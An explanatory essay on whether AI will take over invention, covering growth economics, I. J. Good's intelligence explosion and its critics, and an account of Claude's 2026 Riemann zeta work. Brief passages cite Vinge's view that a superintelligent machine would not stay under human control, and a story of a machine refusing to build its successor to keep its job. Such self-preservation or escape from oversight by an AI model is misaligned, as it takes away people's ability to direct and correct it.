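# Will AI rather than people drive technological progress, and what part will people play?

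## What it means to drive technological progress, and why people have done it so far

Technological progress is the discovery and spread of better ways of making and doing things, from ploughs to vaccines. For nearly all of history, people made the discoveries, using machines as tools. Artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks which once required human thought, has begun to change that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists among AI's recent results a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The idea that machines might take over invention altogether dates back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still,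 setting off an "intelligence explosion".

People who discuss whether AI will drive technological progress often treat three claims as one: that AI helps human inventors, that AI does most of the inventing, and that AI decides what gets invented. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two.

It is easiest to show that AI can help people find ideas. In a talk at the San Francisco Fed, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles (Chad) Jones gave an example from research on how many people there should be in the future. Solving one version of that problem takes Jones an hour or two at a whiteboard. After solving one, Jones gave it to o1 Pro, an OpenAI model now well behind the best, which produced five pages of equations and the right answer in five minutes. Jones admits to some luck, since the model made mistakes on later problems, but counts the gain in productivity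 as real. The talk leaves open whether AI will replace Jones at finding ideas. In this example, Jones had picked the problem and already knew the answer.

"Driving" technological progress can mean doing the work or setting its direction, and people could do one while AI does the other. Computers can invert a matrix (a routine calculation on a table of numbers) at enormous speed, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test", as Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A drug company could hand nearly all its scientific reasoning to AI while its directors still choose which hypotheses to test. It could also let an AI set the programme for a laboratory full of human technicians.

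### Five steps, and an electric lamp

Invention takes five steps: choosing a problem, having an idea, testing it, checking the result, and putting it to use. Thomas Edison's electric lamp is a familiar example.

In 1878 Edison chose to work on the problem of making an electric light that households would buy in place of gas. Arc lamps already lit some streets, but they were far too bright for a living room. The idea was a thin filament with high electrical resistance, glowing inside a glass bulb with almost no air in it. Other inventors had been making wires glow for decades. High resistance made the lamp commercially practical because such a lamp draws little current, so thin, affordable copper wires can supply a whole district. Assistants at Edison's laboratory in Menlo Park, New Jersey, tested one filament after another through 1879 until, that October, a carbonised cotton thread glowed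 for many hours. In 1880 the physicists Henry Rowland and George Barker checked the result by measuring the lamps' efficiency themselves. Putting the lamp to use required a generating station, underground cables and customers. The Pearl Street station in Manhattan began supplying customers in September 1882.

Even then, most of the benefit lay decades ahead. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones as writing that electrification had transformed factories and city life about fifty years after Edison's first experiments with lighting.

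No single person took all five steps, and different kinds of worker could take different steps. If people set a problem and an AI had the idea and ran the tests, the AI would do much of the inventing without deciding what got invented. That decision is made mostly by whoever chooses the problem, and partly by whoever chooses which finished inventions to pay to put to use.

### Why economists trace growth to ideas

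Who takes these steps matters for living standards as well as for credit, because economists trace their long-run growth to new ideas. The reasoning starts from a property of ideas that was central to the economist Paul Romer's Nobel-winning work. Most goods are *rival*: if one person eats an apple, nobody else can. Ideas are non-rival, so billions of people can benefit from the same vaccine design at once. Jones compares an idea with a computer. An employer needs a million computers to make a million workers more productive with them, but one new idea can serve all of those workers.

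A person's income therefore depends on the total number of ideas that anyone has found, not on that person's share of them. So far, ideas have come from people such as researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. When more people search, they find more ideas, and more ideas make everybody richer, so income per person depends on the number of people looking for ideas.

Because ideas cross borders, this claim concerns everyone who shares a pool of ideas, and it doesn't imply that populous countries should be rich. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer because it had the schooling and institutions to use what people elsewhere had invented.

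### The idea production function

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from the number of researchers and the ideas already found. A standard one, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) use in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of economic models of very capable AI, goes back to work by Jones in 1995:

growth of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, meaning the accumulated stock of useful ideas. Economists infer it from productivity, which is how much a given quantity of labour and equipment produces. "Growth of A" is the percentage increase in A per year. L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general.

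The exponent λ (lambda) describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If λ is below 1, they produce less than twice, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns to research, meaning how much harder the next advance becomes as a field progresses. If β is 0, past progress makes the next advance no harder. If β is 3.1, doubling A divides the growth rate by 2^3.1, or about 8.6, so (with λ = 1) a country would need about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep technology growing at its old pace.

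What growth can such an economy sustain? Suppose A rises by the same percentage every year. The right-hand side of the equation must then stay constant too. As the workforce grows, L^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of L. As technology advances, A^(−β) falls at β times the growth rate of A. The rise and the fall cancel only if

λ × growth of L = β × growth of A

and dividing both sides by β gives

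steady growth of A = λ × growth of L ÷ β.

If λ = 1, β = 3.1 and the research workforce grows 4% a year, ideas grow by 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. θ does not affect this rate. A one-off improvement, such as a better microscope or a faster library, therefore raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate.

The number of researchers also drops out of the formula for long-run growth, but its growth rate remains. If the workforce stops growing, each advance is still harder than the last, and with the same parameter values, technology's growth rate falls from 1.3% a year to half that after 25 years and a quarter after 75. If the workforce instead doubles overnight and then goes back to growing 4% a year, growth jumps to 2.6% and then sinks back towards 1.3%, leaving technology about 25% above the path it would otherwise have followed. A lasting increase in growth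 requires a permanently higher rate of workforce growth, or a change in λ or β.

### A million years of population

Economists had long found the link between population and progress awkward because it did not seem to fit the facts. Kremer tested it over the longest stretch of history available. The simplest version of his model assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. In the notation above, everyone counts as a researcher, λ is 1 and β is 0. The model also assumes that technology limited population for most of history. When people learned to grow more food, the population grew until income per head was back where it started. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth *rate* of population should rise in proportion to population itself, which is much faster than exponential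 growth.

Estimates of world population broadly fit this account. Kremer puts growth at less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it was about 2%. The early figures are rough, but three other sets of historical estimates show the same pattern. Growth slowed after the 1960s, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes, since people in rich societies have fewer children.

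A sceptic could reply that progress sped up for some other reason and population growth followed. Kremer answers by comparing groups of people who lost almost all contact with each other around 10,000 BC, when the polar ice melted and the seas rose over the land bridges. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have pulled ahead by the time Columbus's voyage restored contact.

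| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Europe, Asia, Africa) | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | none | none |

The level of technology followed the same order as land area. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The population of Flinders Island, off Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. If size made no difference, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five would do so one time in 120.

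That is suggestive, but the evidence comes from only five places and one run of history. The regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. When Kremer used the model to estimate actual densities, it put the regions in the right order but got the size of the gap wrong. It gave the Americas about 0.06 people per square kilometre, compared with 0.36 in the table.

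### Ideas get harder to find

Kremer's simplest model does not fit the twentieth century. With β at zero, technology should have grown faster and faster as the number of researchers rose, but it did not. Conversable Economist reproduces Jones's account that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Several of these inventions also automated parts of research, but none appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

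*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, and measures both across industries, products and firms. Research effort rose steeply while productivity fell. The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

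Trammell and Korinek report that Bloom and colleagues put the ratio λ/β at about one third for the economy as a whole. The worked example above, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, uses roughly that value. The ratio varies greatly between fields. Chips improved about five times as fast as the number of researchers working on them grew, which gives a ratio of about 5, or a β of only 0.2 if λ is 1. This is consistent with the rise in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found, since at β = 0.2, twenty doublings multiply the number of researchers needed by 16, close to their figure of 18. Chip research is therefore an example of the enormous rise in effort for which the study is famous, but the improvement in chips was unusually large relative to that rise.

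A β as high as 3 is hard to reconcile with the ancient acceleration in population growth that Kremer describes. Kremer showed that this acceleration is compatible with some diminishing returns. With β = 1, population growth still rises with population, though less than proportionally. With β = 3, the same formula gives no acceleration unless land's share in production was below one-third, a share Kremer calls generous. Perhaps ideas were easier to build on when there were fewer of them. Estimates from the past few decades may not hold for other periods, including future ones.

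People also disagree about what the slowdown in productivity means. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that ideas may instead have become harder to *sell*. If so, the problem is putting inventions to use, and adding researchers of any kind would raise growth less than the equation implies. This doesn't easily explain Bloom and colleagues' evidence on chips, since chip makers had no difficulty selling better chips and still needed far more people to design them. The argument is more convincing for the economy as a whole.

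### What machines would change

If ideas keep getting harder to find, growth depends on the research workforce continuing to expand. Rich countries have managed this by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, the workforce can grow only as fast as the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, the formula gives growth in ideas of about 0.3% a year. Trammell and Korinek also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as the profession grew. Allowing for this, Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β at about three fifths instead of one third.

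Training an experienced scientist takes at least a couple of decades, however much money is spent, while more computer chips can be bought this year. Anyone who had a program able to do a researcher's job could run a second copy for the price of the hardware and electricity. Every copy could be of the best model available, so average ability need not fall as the number of copies grows.

Trammell and Korinek start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, they calculate, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown by around 130% a year, compared with the 4% in the example. If the software needed a hundred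 times the brain's computation, the same chips would support only 100,000 virtual researchers, but at the recent pace, growth in computing capacity would make up the difference in under six years.

Genewein and colleagues count improvements in software as well. They multiply three yearly trends: 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, 2.5 times as much spending, and algorithms that need a third of the computation for the same result. Together these give about an 11-fold increase each year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years of this would multiply effective computing power by 10 billion. For every copy of an AI system that can run today, 10 billion could run then, which is more than the number of people. They caution that spending may not keep growing so fast and that more advanced systems may each need far more computation.

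Machines would also bring back something like Kremer's loop. For most of history, new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. That ended when rising incomes led parents to have fewer children. With automated research, ideas would raise output, the extra output would pay for more chips, and those chips would do more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study when such loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and produce explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

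How much adding many machine researchers would speed up progress depends on λ, and there is little evidence about its value. Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio of λ to β but, as Trammell and Korinek point out, they could not tell whether both are high or both are very low. If both are near zero, adding researchers, whether human or machine, would make little difference. That could happen if experiments must be done in sequence, so that extra researchers would only wait for results. But machines might work together better than people do, because people share knowledge slowly, through speech and writing, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger, closely connected system.

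All of this assumes that a machine can do every task a researcher does. If an AI can do only some of them, its effect depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, every task is essential, meaning that no amount of the others can replace it.

In many fields, testing seems to be a necessary task that improves slowly. Economists call such a task a weak link, and it limits the output of the whole process. Trammell and Korinek raise a related possibility, that research needs information which only real economic activity generates. If so, even a very large number of AI researchers as capable as Einstein would eventually run short of it. In Edison's laboratory, the bottleneck was the vacuum pump. His assistants could have carbonised ten thousand more threads, but without a good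 pump each would have burned up almost as soon as the current came on.

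## I. J. Good's 1965 argument that one machine would be the last invention people need make

Good worked as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture to researchers at IBM, he argued that once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could design a better one. People would then hand over every problem of science and technology to machines, and would no longer need to work.

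The version that people still quote comes from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It fills a few sentences of a long paper, most of which concerns how brains might store meaning. Laid out in order, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
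3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make.
4. This holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Much of Good's conclusion follows from his definition, because a machine that beats every person at every kind of thinking also beats every engineer at design. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, and no single person designs a modern computer. A machine could outdo the best engineer alive and still do less than the thousands of engineers who built it. Good had partly answered this objection in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), where he said that several machines could link up and act as one.

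Good predicted that people would no longer need to invent, not that they would stop. His definition of the machine covers choosing a problem, having an idea and checking a result, since people do these mostly by thinking. It covers testing an idea and putting it to use only in part, because much of both is physical work.

Good's proviso about docility reflected a concern he had already raised. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he cited another writer's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world. He valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. A machine that nobody controlled might still do all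 the inventing, but people would have no say in what it invented.

Good also replied to two objections. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that nobody need build a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would not be worth the money, but thought that anyone who could build one could probably reach ultraintelligence for twice the money. The other objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

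Good thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both dates were wrong, but his guess about the method was much better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, trained partly by rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Good's argument requires a machine that can have ideas of its own. People had objected that machines cannot do this since the 1840s, when the English inventor Charles Babbage was planning the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never finished. In her notes on the engine, the mathematician Ada Lovelace warned that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She did expect it to help science indirectly, because people would see known truths in a new light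 when they arranged them for the engine. On this view, a machine could take over the calculations in a test, but people would have to supply every idea.

Turing (1950), writing when only a handful of electronic computers existed, thought the evidence Lovelace had supported her view that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. But he thought she was wrong if she meant that no machine could. The Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could run the program of any other digital computer. So if any digital computer can originate something, the Analytical Engine could too, given the right program.

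Another form of the objection is that a machine never does anything really new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown from what they were taught. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing said machines surprised him all the time, because he had not worked out beforehand what they would do. A person can write every line of a program and have no idea what it will print, but he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict the next output by studying the earlier ones.

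Surprising people proves little, since even a pair of dice can do it. The point about consequences is stronger, at least for mathematics, where every theorem already follows from the axioms and the only difficulty is finding it. Good gave an example from the early theorem-proving programs. To show that a triangle AOB with two equal sides also has two equal angles, a program compared the triangle with its mirror image, BOA, and found that the two match. Good thought some of the programs' proofs were better than any the programmers would have come up with, though the Greek geometer Pappus had already used the mirror-image proof in late antiquity.

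Turing admitted that most machines respond to an idea as a piano string responds to a hammer, sounding briefly and then falling silent. He compared minds to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a larger pile the disturbance keeps growing. He suggested that most human minds are subcritical, producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they receive. A few are supercritical and can turn one idea into a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. He proposed writing a program like a child's mind and educating it, but did not claim to have shown that this would work. He described the pile analogy as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

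### How Vinge and Bostrom restated the claim

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge brought Good's argument to a much wider audience. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that once a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, it will create still greater intelligences in less and less time. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had described the runaway correctly but had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge therefore denied that the machine would stay docile, as Good's proviso required. He also accepted that the runaway might not happen. If nobody managed to automate design work, hardware would eventually stop improving, leaving very powerful computers that never "woke up".

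The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "seed" program that writes a smarter version of itself, which then writes a smarter one, with each round faster than the last. In his scenario, the program far exceeds human ability within weeks or even hours. But his case for the *last invention* does not depend on speed. A superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people are, so even if one took decades to arrive, people would not need to invent anything more after that. Someone can therefore accept that a machine could be the last necessary invention and still doubt the intelligence explosion.

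### Does self-improvement have to explode?

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the premise that a machine could design better machines. A short calculation shows that this inference needs a further premise.

Let S be a machine's ability, measured by how much design work it does in a day, and let the first machine have S = 1. Suppose that each extra point of ability takes an amount of work equal to S^β, where β again measures diminishing returns. The speed of improvement is the work done divided by the work that each point takes:

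dS/dt = S ÷ S^β = S^(1−β)

If S starts at 1, then S = (1 + βt)^(1/β), or e^t when β = 0. Three values of β give very different growth in S.

| Time (t) | β = 0.5: S = (1 + t/2)² | β = 0: S = e^t | β = −0.5: S = (1 − t/2)^(−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | about 22,000 | (none) |

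The machine improves itself in every column. With β = 0.5, each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. With β = 0, every doubling takes the same time. With β = −0.5, improvement gets easier, and each doubling takes only about 0.7 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into two units of time, much as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2. Self-improvement alone therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Bostrom's condition that each round is faster than the last amounts to assuming that β is negative.

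The idea production function measures an advance as a percentage gain rather than in points, so if machines did all the research, β = 0 here would correspond to β = 1 in that function (with λ = 1). The figure of 0.2 for computer chips is below that dividing line, on the explosive side, and the figure of 3.1 for the whole economy is well above it.

Good's guesses about cost imply that he expected improvement to stay cheap. Besides the doubling of cost he mentioned in reply to Bowden, he supposed that once engineers had a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby, one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. He gave no measurements to support either guess. He thought it possible but unlikely that machine intelligence would hit a ceiling, and if it did, he put his hopes in specially bred human geniuses.

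No real machine reaches infinite ability. The infinite value means that growth would keep speeding up until something missing from the equation, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, held it back. Good's argument does not require infinite ability, because by "explosive" he meant far faster than has ever occurred in any science. Whether growth is that fast depends on the unit of time as well as on β. If t counts months, a machine with β = 0.5 is 49 times as able after a year and about 3,700 times as able after ten. If t counts decades, even the machine with β = −0.5 only quadruples its ability in the first ten years. Someone could therefore reject the mathematical explosion and still expect a period of the upheaval that Good had in mind.

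### Frey's case that people remain necessary

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, disputes the last-invention claim in a Taipei Times essay (2026). He grants, for the sake of argument, that future systems can learn, experiment and find new solutions. He still thinks the claim fails, partly because discovery is limited by its weakest step, and a drug that never gets through trials and manufacture helps nobody. His objection is to Good's conclusion, not to the premise about design. A defender can reply that Good spoke only of inventing, and that running a factory is different work. That reply fits Good's wording, but anyone who makes it concedes that people might still have plenty to do in putting inventions to use.

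Frey also disputes the definition, because he thinks intelligence is not a single quantity and a machine with more of it does not simply replace a person with less. He argues that the machine would have to outperform people who are using it, and that as long as the two have different blind spots, they will do better together than either would alone. His example is the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the top programs by steering them into positions unlike those in their training. The World Economic Forum's *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026) quotes Frey as concluding that nobody can be sure how well a superhuman program will work when circumstances change, and that AI will need new ideas as well as more data and computing power.

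The Go result shows the risk of judging a machine by its average performance. A machine with such a flaw in its play doesn't surpass people at everything, so it isn't ultraintelligent in Good's sense. An ultraintelligent machine may therefore be harder to build, and harder to recognise, than people might infer from a string of victories. The result is also weaker evidence for the value of human partners than it looks, because the researchers found the flaw by training another program to search for it, and the amateur then learned the trick. Coming up with new ideas about AI is part of the design work that Good expected machines to take over.

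Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working very closely together until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. The machine would supply speed and accuracy, and the person would supply imagination. He thought this stage would pass. He pointed out that much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master, and a program can carry out routine. So Frey and Good disagree about whether some part of human judgement never becomes routine.

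Frey's remaining argument concerns know-how that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's car factories to learn what no blueprint contained: the order of the work, the tools and the daily fixing of problems on the shop floor. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for a similar reason. If invention depends on such knowledge, a machine could be superb at every intellectual activity and still lack the knowledge it needs to invent. Frey expects the reply that sensors and cameras could record everything, and answers that workers might not share what they know and that European privacy law would hinder the recording.

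A defender of Good's argument has two better replies. The delegations did learn a good deal by going to look, but a machine with cameras and robot arms could do that too. It could also work out its own production method by trial and error. Both would take time, since trial and error on a factory floor can go no faster than the factory does. Privacy law limits what companies may do with a machine, not what the machine can do, and governments can change it. Frey's essay ends with the condition that responsibility would have to be automated along with thinking. That has less to do with who does the inventing than with who decides what to invent and answers for the results.

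### Mokyr on ladders and institutions

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, made remarks in 2026 that bear on two of Good's assumptions, though he does not argue with Good by name. The first assumption is that improvement stays easy enough. Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026) quotes from Mokyr's Nobel lecture, in which he separates growth through new technology from growth through investment, trade and better institutions. Investment, trade and institutions all face diminishing returns, which Mokyr calls the "curse of concavity", but technology may escape them. Pessimists complain that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit, and Mokyr replies that science keeps supplying taller ladders. His example is the laser, which helped physicists detect gravitational waves, chemists analyse proteins and a Mars rover examine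 rocks.

In terms of the equation, Mokyr is saying that β need not be constant. Research gets harder along any one path until a new instrument makes a whole set of problems easier. This favours Good's argument, particularly if AI is such an instrument. CEIBS's *Will AI drive the next wave of innovation—or stall it?*, an account of a speech Mokyr gave in Shanghai in March 2026, describes AI as strengthening the loop in which science produces tools and tools advance science. The same account also gives the pessimists' best case, which is that the cost of developing a new drug, after inflation, has roughly doubled every nine years since 1950. Computers, lasers and gene sequencing all arrived during that period, so better tools do not always outweigh the growing difficulty of research.

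Good also assumed that the ability to invent is enough for inventions to appear. Joel Mokyr gives counterexamples in Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), an interview about economic history. He points out that upper-class Romans could read, had glass, and presumably lost their close vision in middle age. Seneca noticed that a glass of water magnifies whatever is behind it, yet no Roman made spectacles. Mokyr suspects that scholars despised manual work and never talked to craftsmen, and that Romans didn't look for improvements because they had no notion of progress. In the Industrial Revolution, by contrast, Britain's advantage lay largely in skilled workers who could scale up, install and maintain inventions.

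According to CEIBS, innovation depends on rewards for new ideas, open competition between them, freedom for scientists to move, and a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent. Mokyr worries more about losing these conditions than about running out of ideas. A defender of Good would say that an ultraintelligent machine would have spotted the market for spectacles and ignored the social standing of glassworkers. Good even expected machines to give useful political and economic advice, and joked that people would follow it if the machines came in impressive enough boxes. But people would still have to act on that advice, and as long as they control money, laws and laboratories, they can leave even an ultraintelligent machine's good inventions unused.

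Good defines his machine as having every intellectual skill, but the definition cannot show that such a machine will ever exist. That depends on whether actual machines can carry out each of the five steps of invention, and a machine could manage some of them long before the others. Whether an explosion would follow depends on β, which researchers can find only by measuring how much work each further advance takes. Mathematics is the easiest field in which to start looking for evidence on the steps, because a mathematician can test an idea without a laboratory and a computer can check a proof line by line.

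## A zeta-function result of August 2026 and the objection that machines lack motives

Some philosophers argue that a machine could have every skill in Good's definition and still invent nothing. On this view, people invent when they are dissatisfied with the things around them, and a computer has no desires or frustrations to make it start.

The best evidence for this comes from the American engineer Henry Petroski, who was writing about stationery, not AI. He argued in *Let Us Now Praise The Humble Post-it* (1992) that new designs come from the failure of existing things to work as people would like. In 1925 Richard Drew, a young technician at the company now called 3M, took waterproof sandpaper to a car body shop and heard the workers cursing. Two-tone paint was in fashion, and whatever they used to hold their masking paper in place tended to spoil the first coat. Drew promised to solve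 the problem, and after two years of experiments he developed masking tape.

The Post-it note fits the theory even better. Spencer Silver, another 3M researcher, discovered a weak adhesive while trying to make strong ones. Nobody could think of a use for it, so 3M filed the formula away. Several years later Art Fry, a 3M engineer who sang in a church choir, grew tired of paper bookmarks falling out of his hymnal. He remembered Silver's adhesive and spent nearly a year and a half turning it into a removable note. 3M already had the adhesive, but it took Fry's annoyance to find a use for it. The publisher of Petroski's book *The Evolution of Useful Things* summarizes the theory by saying that irritation, not necessity, is the mother of invention. *Object Lessons*, a 1993 review of the book on paulrand.design, calls the theory debatable, and Silver's discovery gives some grounds for doubt because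 he was looking for something else.

The British philosopher Margaret Boden supplied the other half of the objection, that computers have no annoyances to work from. In *Robot says* (2018), she argued that the obstacle to all-powerful AI is that computers can't have needs, cravings or desires, not that they lack intelligence. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions* summarises her contrast with living creatures, which must find food, shelter and warmth to survive. A program has goals only in the sense that it has a target. The New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), quotes her remark that such goals "are empty of feeling".

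The philosopher Alva Noë goes further and argues that resistance is part of thinking itself. In *Rage against the machine*, Noë writes that people always have a "pebble in the shoe", a discomfort that makes them do things differently. A pianist's music, for example, comes from struggling with an instrument that is awkward to play. Noë says that computers can make moves in the games people have invented, but that they have no concerns of their own and invent no new games.

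These arguments mix together several things that a machine might lack:

- **A motive to start.** Unless somebody asks it to do something, it sits idle.
- **Persistence.** It doesn't want the answer, so it has no reason to continue after a failure.
- **A sense of which problem matters.** It will work as hard on a pointless question as on a good one.

A machine could fail on one of these and not on the others. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published a mathematical result. We can use it to test all of these, because Anthropic also released annotated transcripts that show who typed what.

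### The request

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The inputs that make the function zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, which he thought very likely, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly ½ and so lie on a single vertical line, the critical line.

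*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the full proof of November 2026. Before then, mathematicians could show only that some share of the zeros lay on the line, and the share they could prove grew slowly. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that it was positive, Norman Levinson raised it to a third in 1974, Brian Conrey to two fifths in 1989, and a team of four to 41.6% in 2020.

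Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked.

Sumner opened the second session by telling Claude to resume and to take "a big leap of faith" in its own capabilities. Claude declined. It replied that 106 ideas had survived the first session. Every one was a known theorem in new words, a statement equivalent to the hypothesis, a numerical check that proved nothing, or close to a tautology. This was "not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder", Claude wrote in the reply, which it later reprinted in the paper on the result, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Claude, 2026).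 When Sumner pressed again, Claude agreed to a full effort, on the understanding that it would report honestly whatever survived.

### A day and a half of failures, and one accident

Claude used subagents, copies of itself that each take on one part of a task. At one stage it had 23 of them working on different lines of attack. It told each one to write out an actual chain of reasoning, name the first step it couldn't justify, and test its argument on functions that resemble the zeta function but are known to break the equivalent of Riemann's rule. An argument that "proved" the rule for those functions too had to be wrong, and most lines of attack failed this way.

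On the evening of 3 August Sumner asked for more ideas. According to Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), Claude listed seven and launched four. One aimed to set an upper limit on the number of zeros *off* the line by counting the negative values in a certain calculation. Within an hour the subagent had worked out that the count would always be zero, which made it useless as a limit. About an hour and a half later it counted the positive values instead, which seemed to show that at least half of all the zeros lie on the line.

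Claude's main session did not accept this. It told Sumner that the claim was extraordinary and that "my prior is that it's wrong". It then had three subagents review the argument. Each looked for a particular weakness without seeing the others' work, and none could refute the argument. A fourth reviewer repaired some technical approximations, another subagent searched the literature for earlier versions, and another re-proved a key step without seeing the original argument.

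The next morning Sumner typed "Push it to ⅔". Claude briefed a new subagent, which worked for about three and a half hours, including a silent stretch of 91 minutes, and found an inequality that gave exactly two thirds. The subagent received no messages from people. After ten rounds of internal review, Claude concluded that more of its own checking would add nothing and that the argument needed "a human analytic number theorist".

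The second session lasted a day and a half and used about 60 subagents. Two developed the main ideas, and 13 gave them ideas. Another 30 looked for new ideas but found none, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Together they ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of short programs. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) of output.

### What Claude proved

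The final figure is 67.2%, up from 41.6%. A reader can follow most of the reasoning with small numbers.

Claude's argument builds a matrix, a square table of numbers, from the zeros in a stretch of the number plane. This example uses a stretch with 300 zeros. The theorem concerns far longer stretches, but the proportions are the same. Every matrix of this kind has a list of numbers called its eigenvalues. Known facts about the primes imply that, wherever the zeros lie, the eigenvalues add up to about 300 and their squares add up to about 400.

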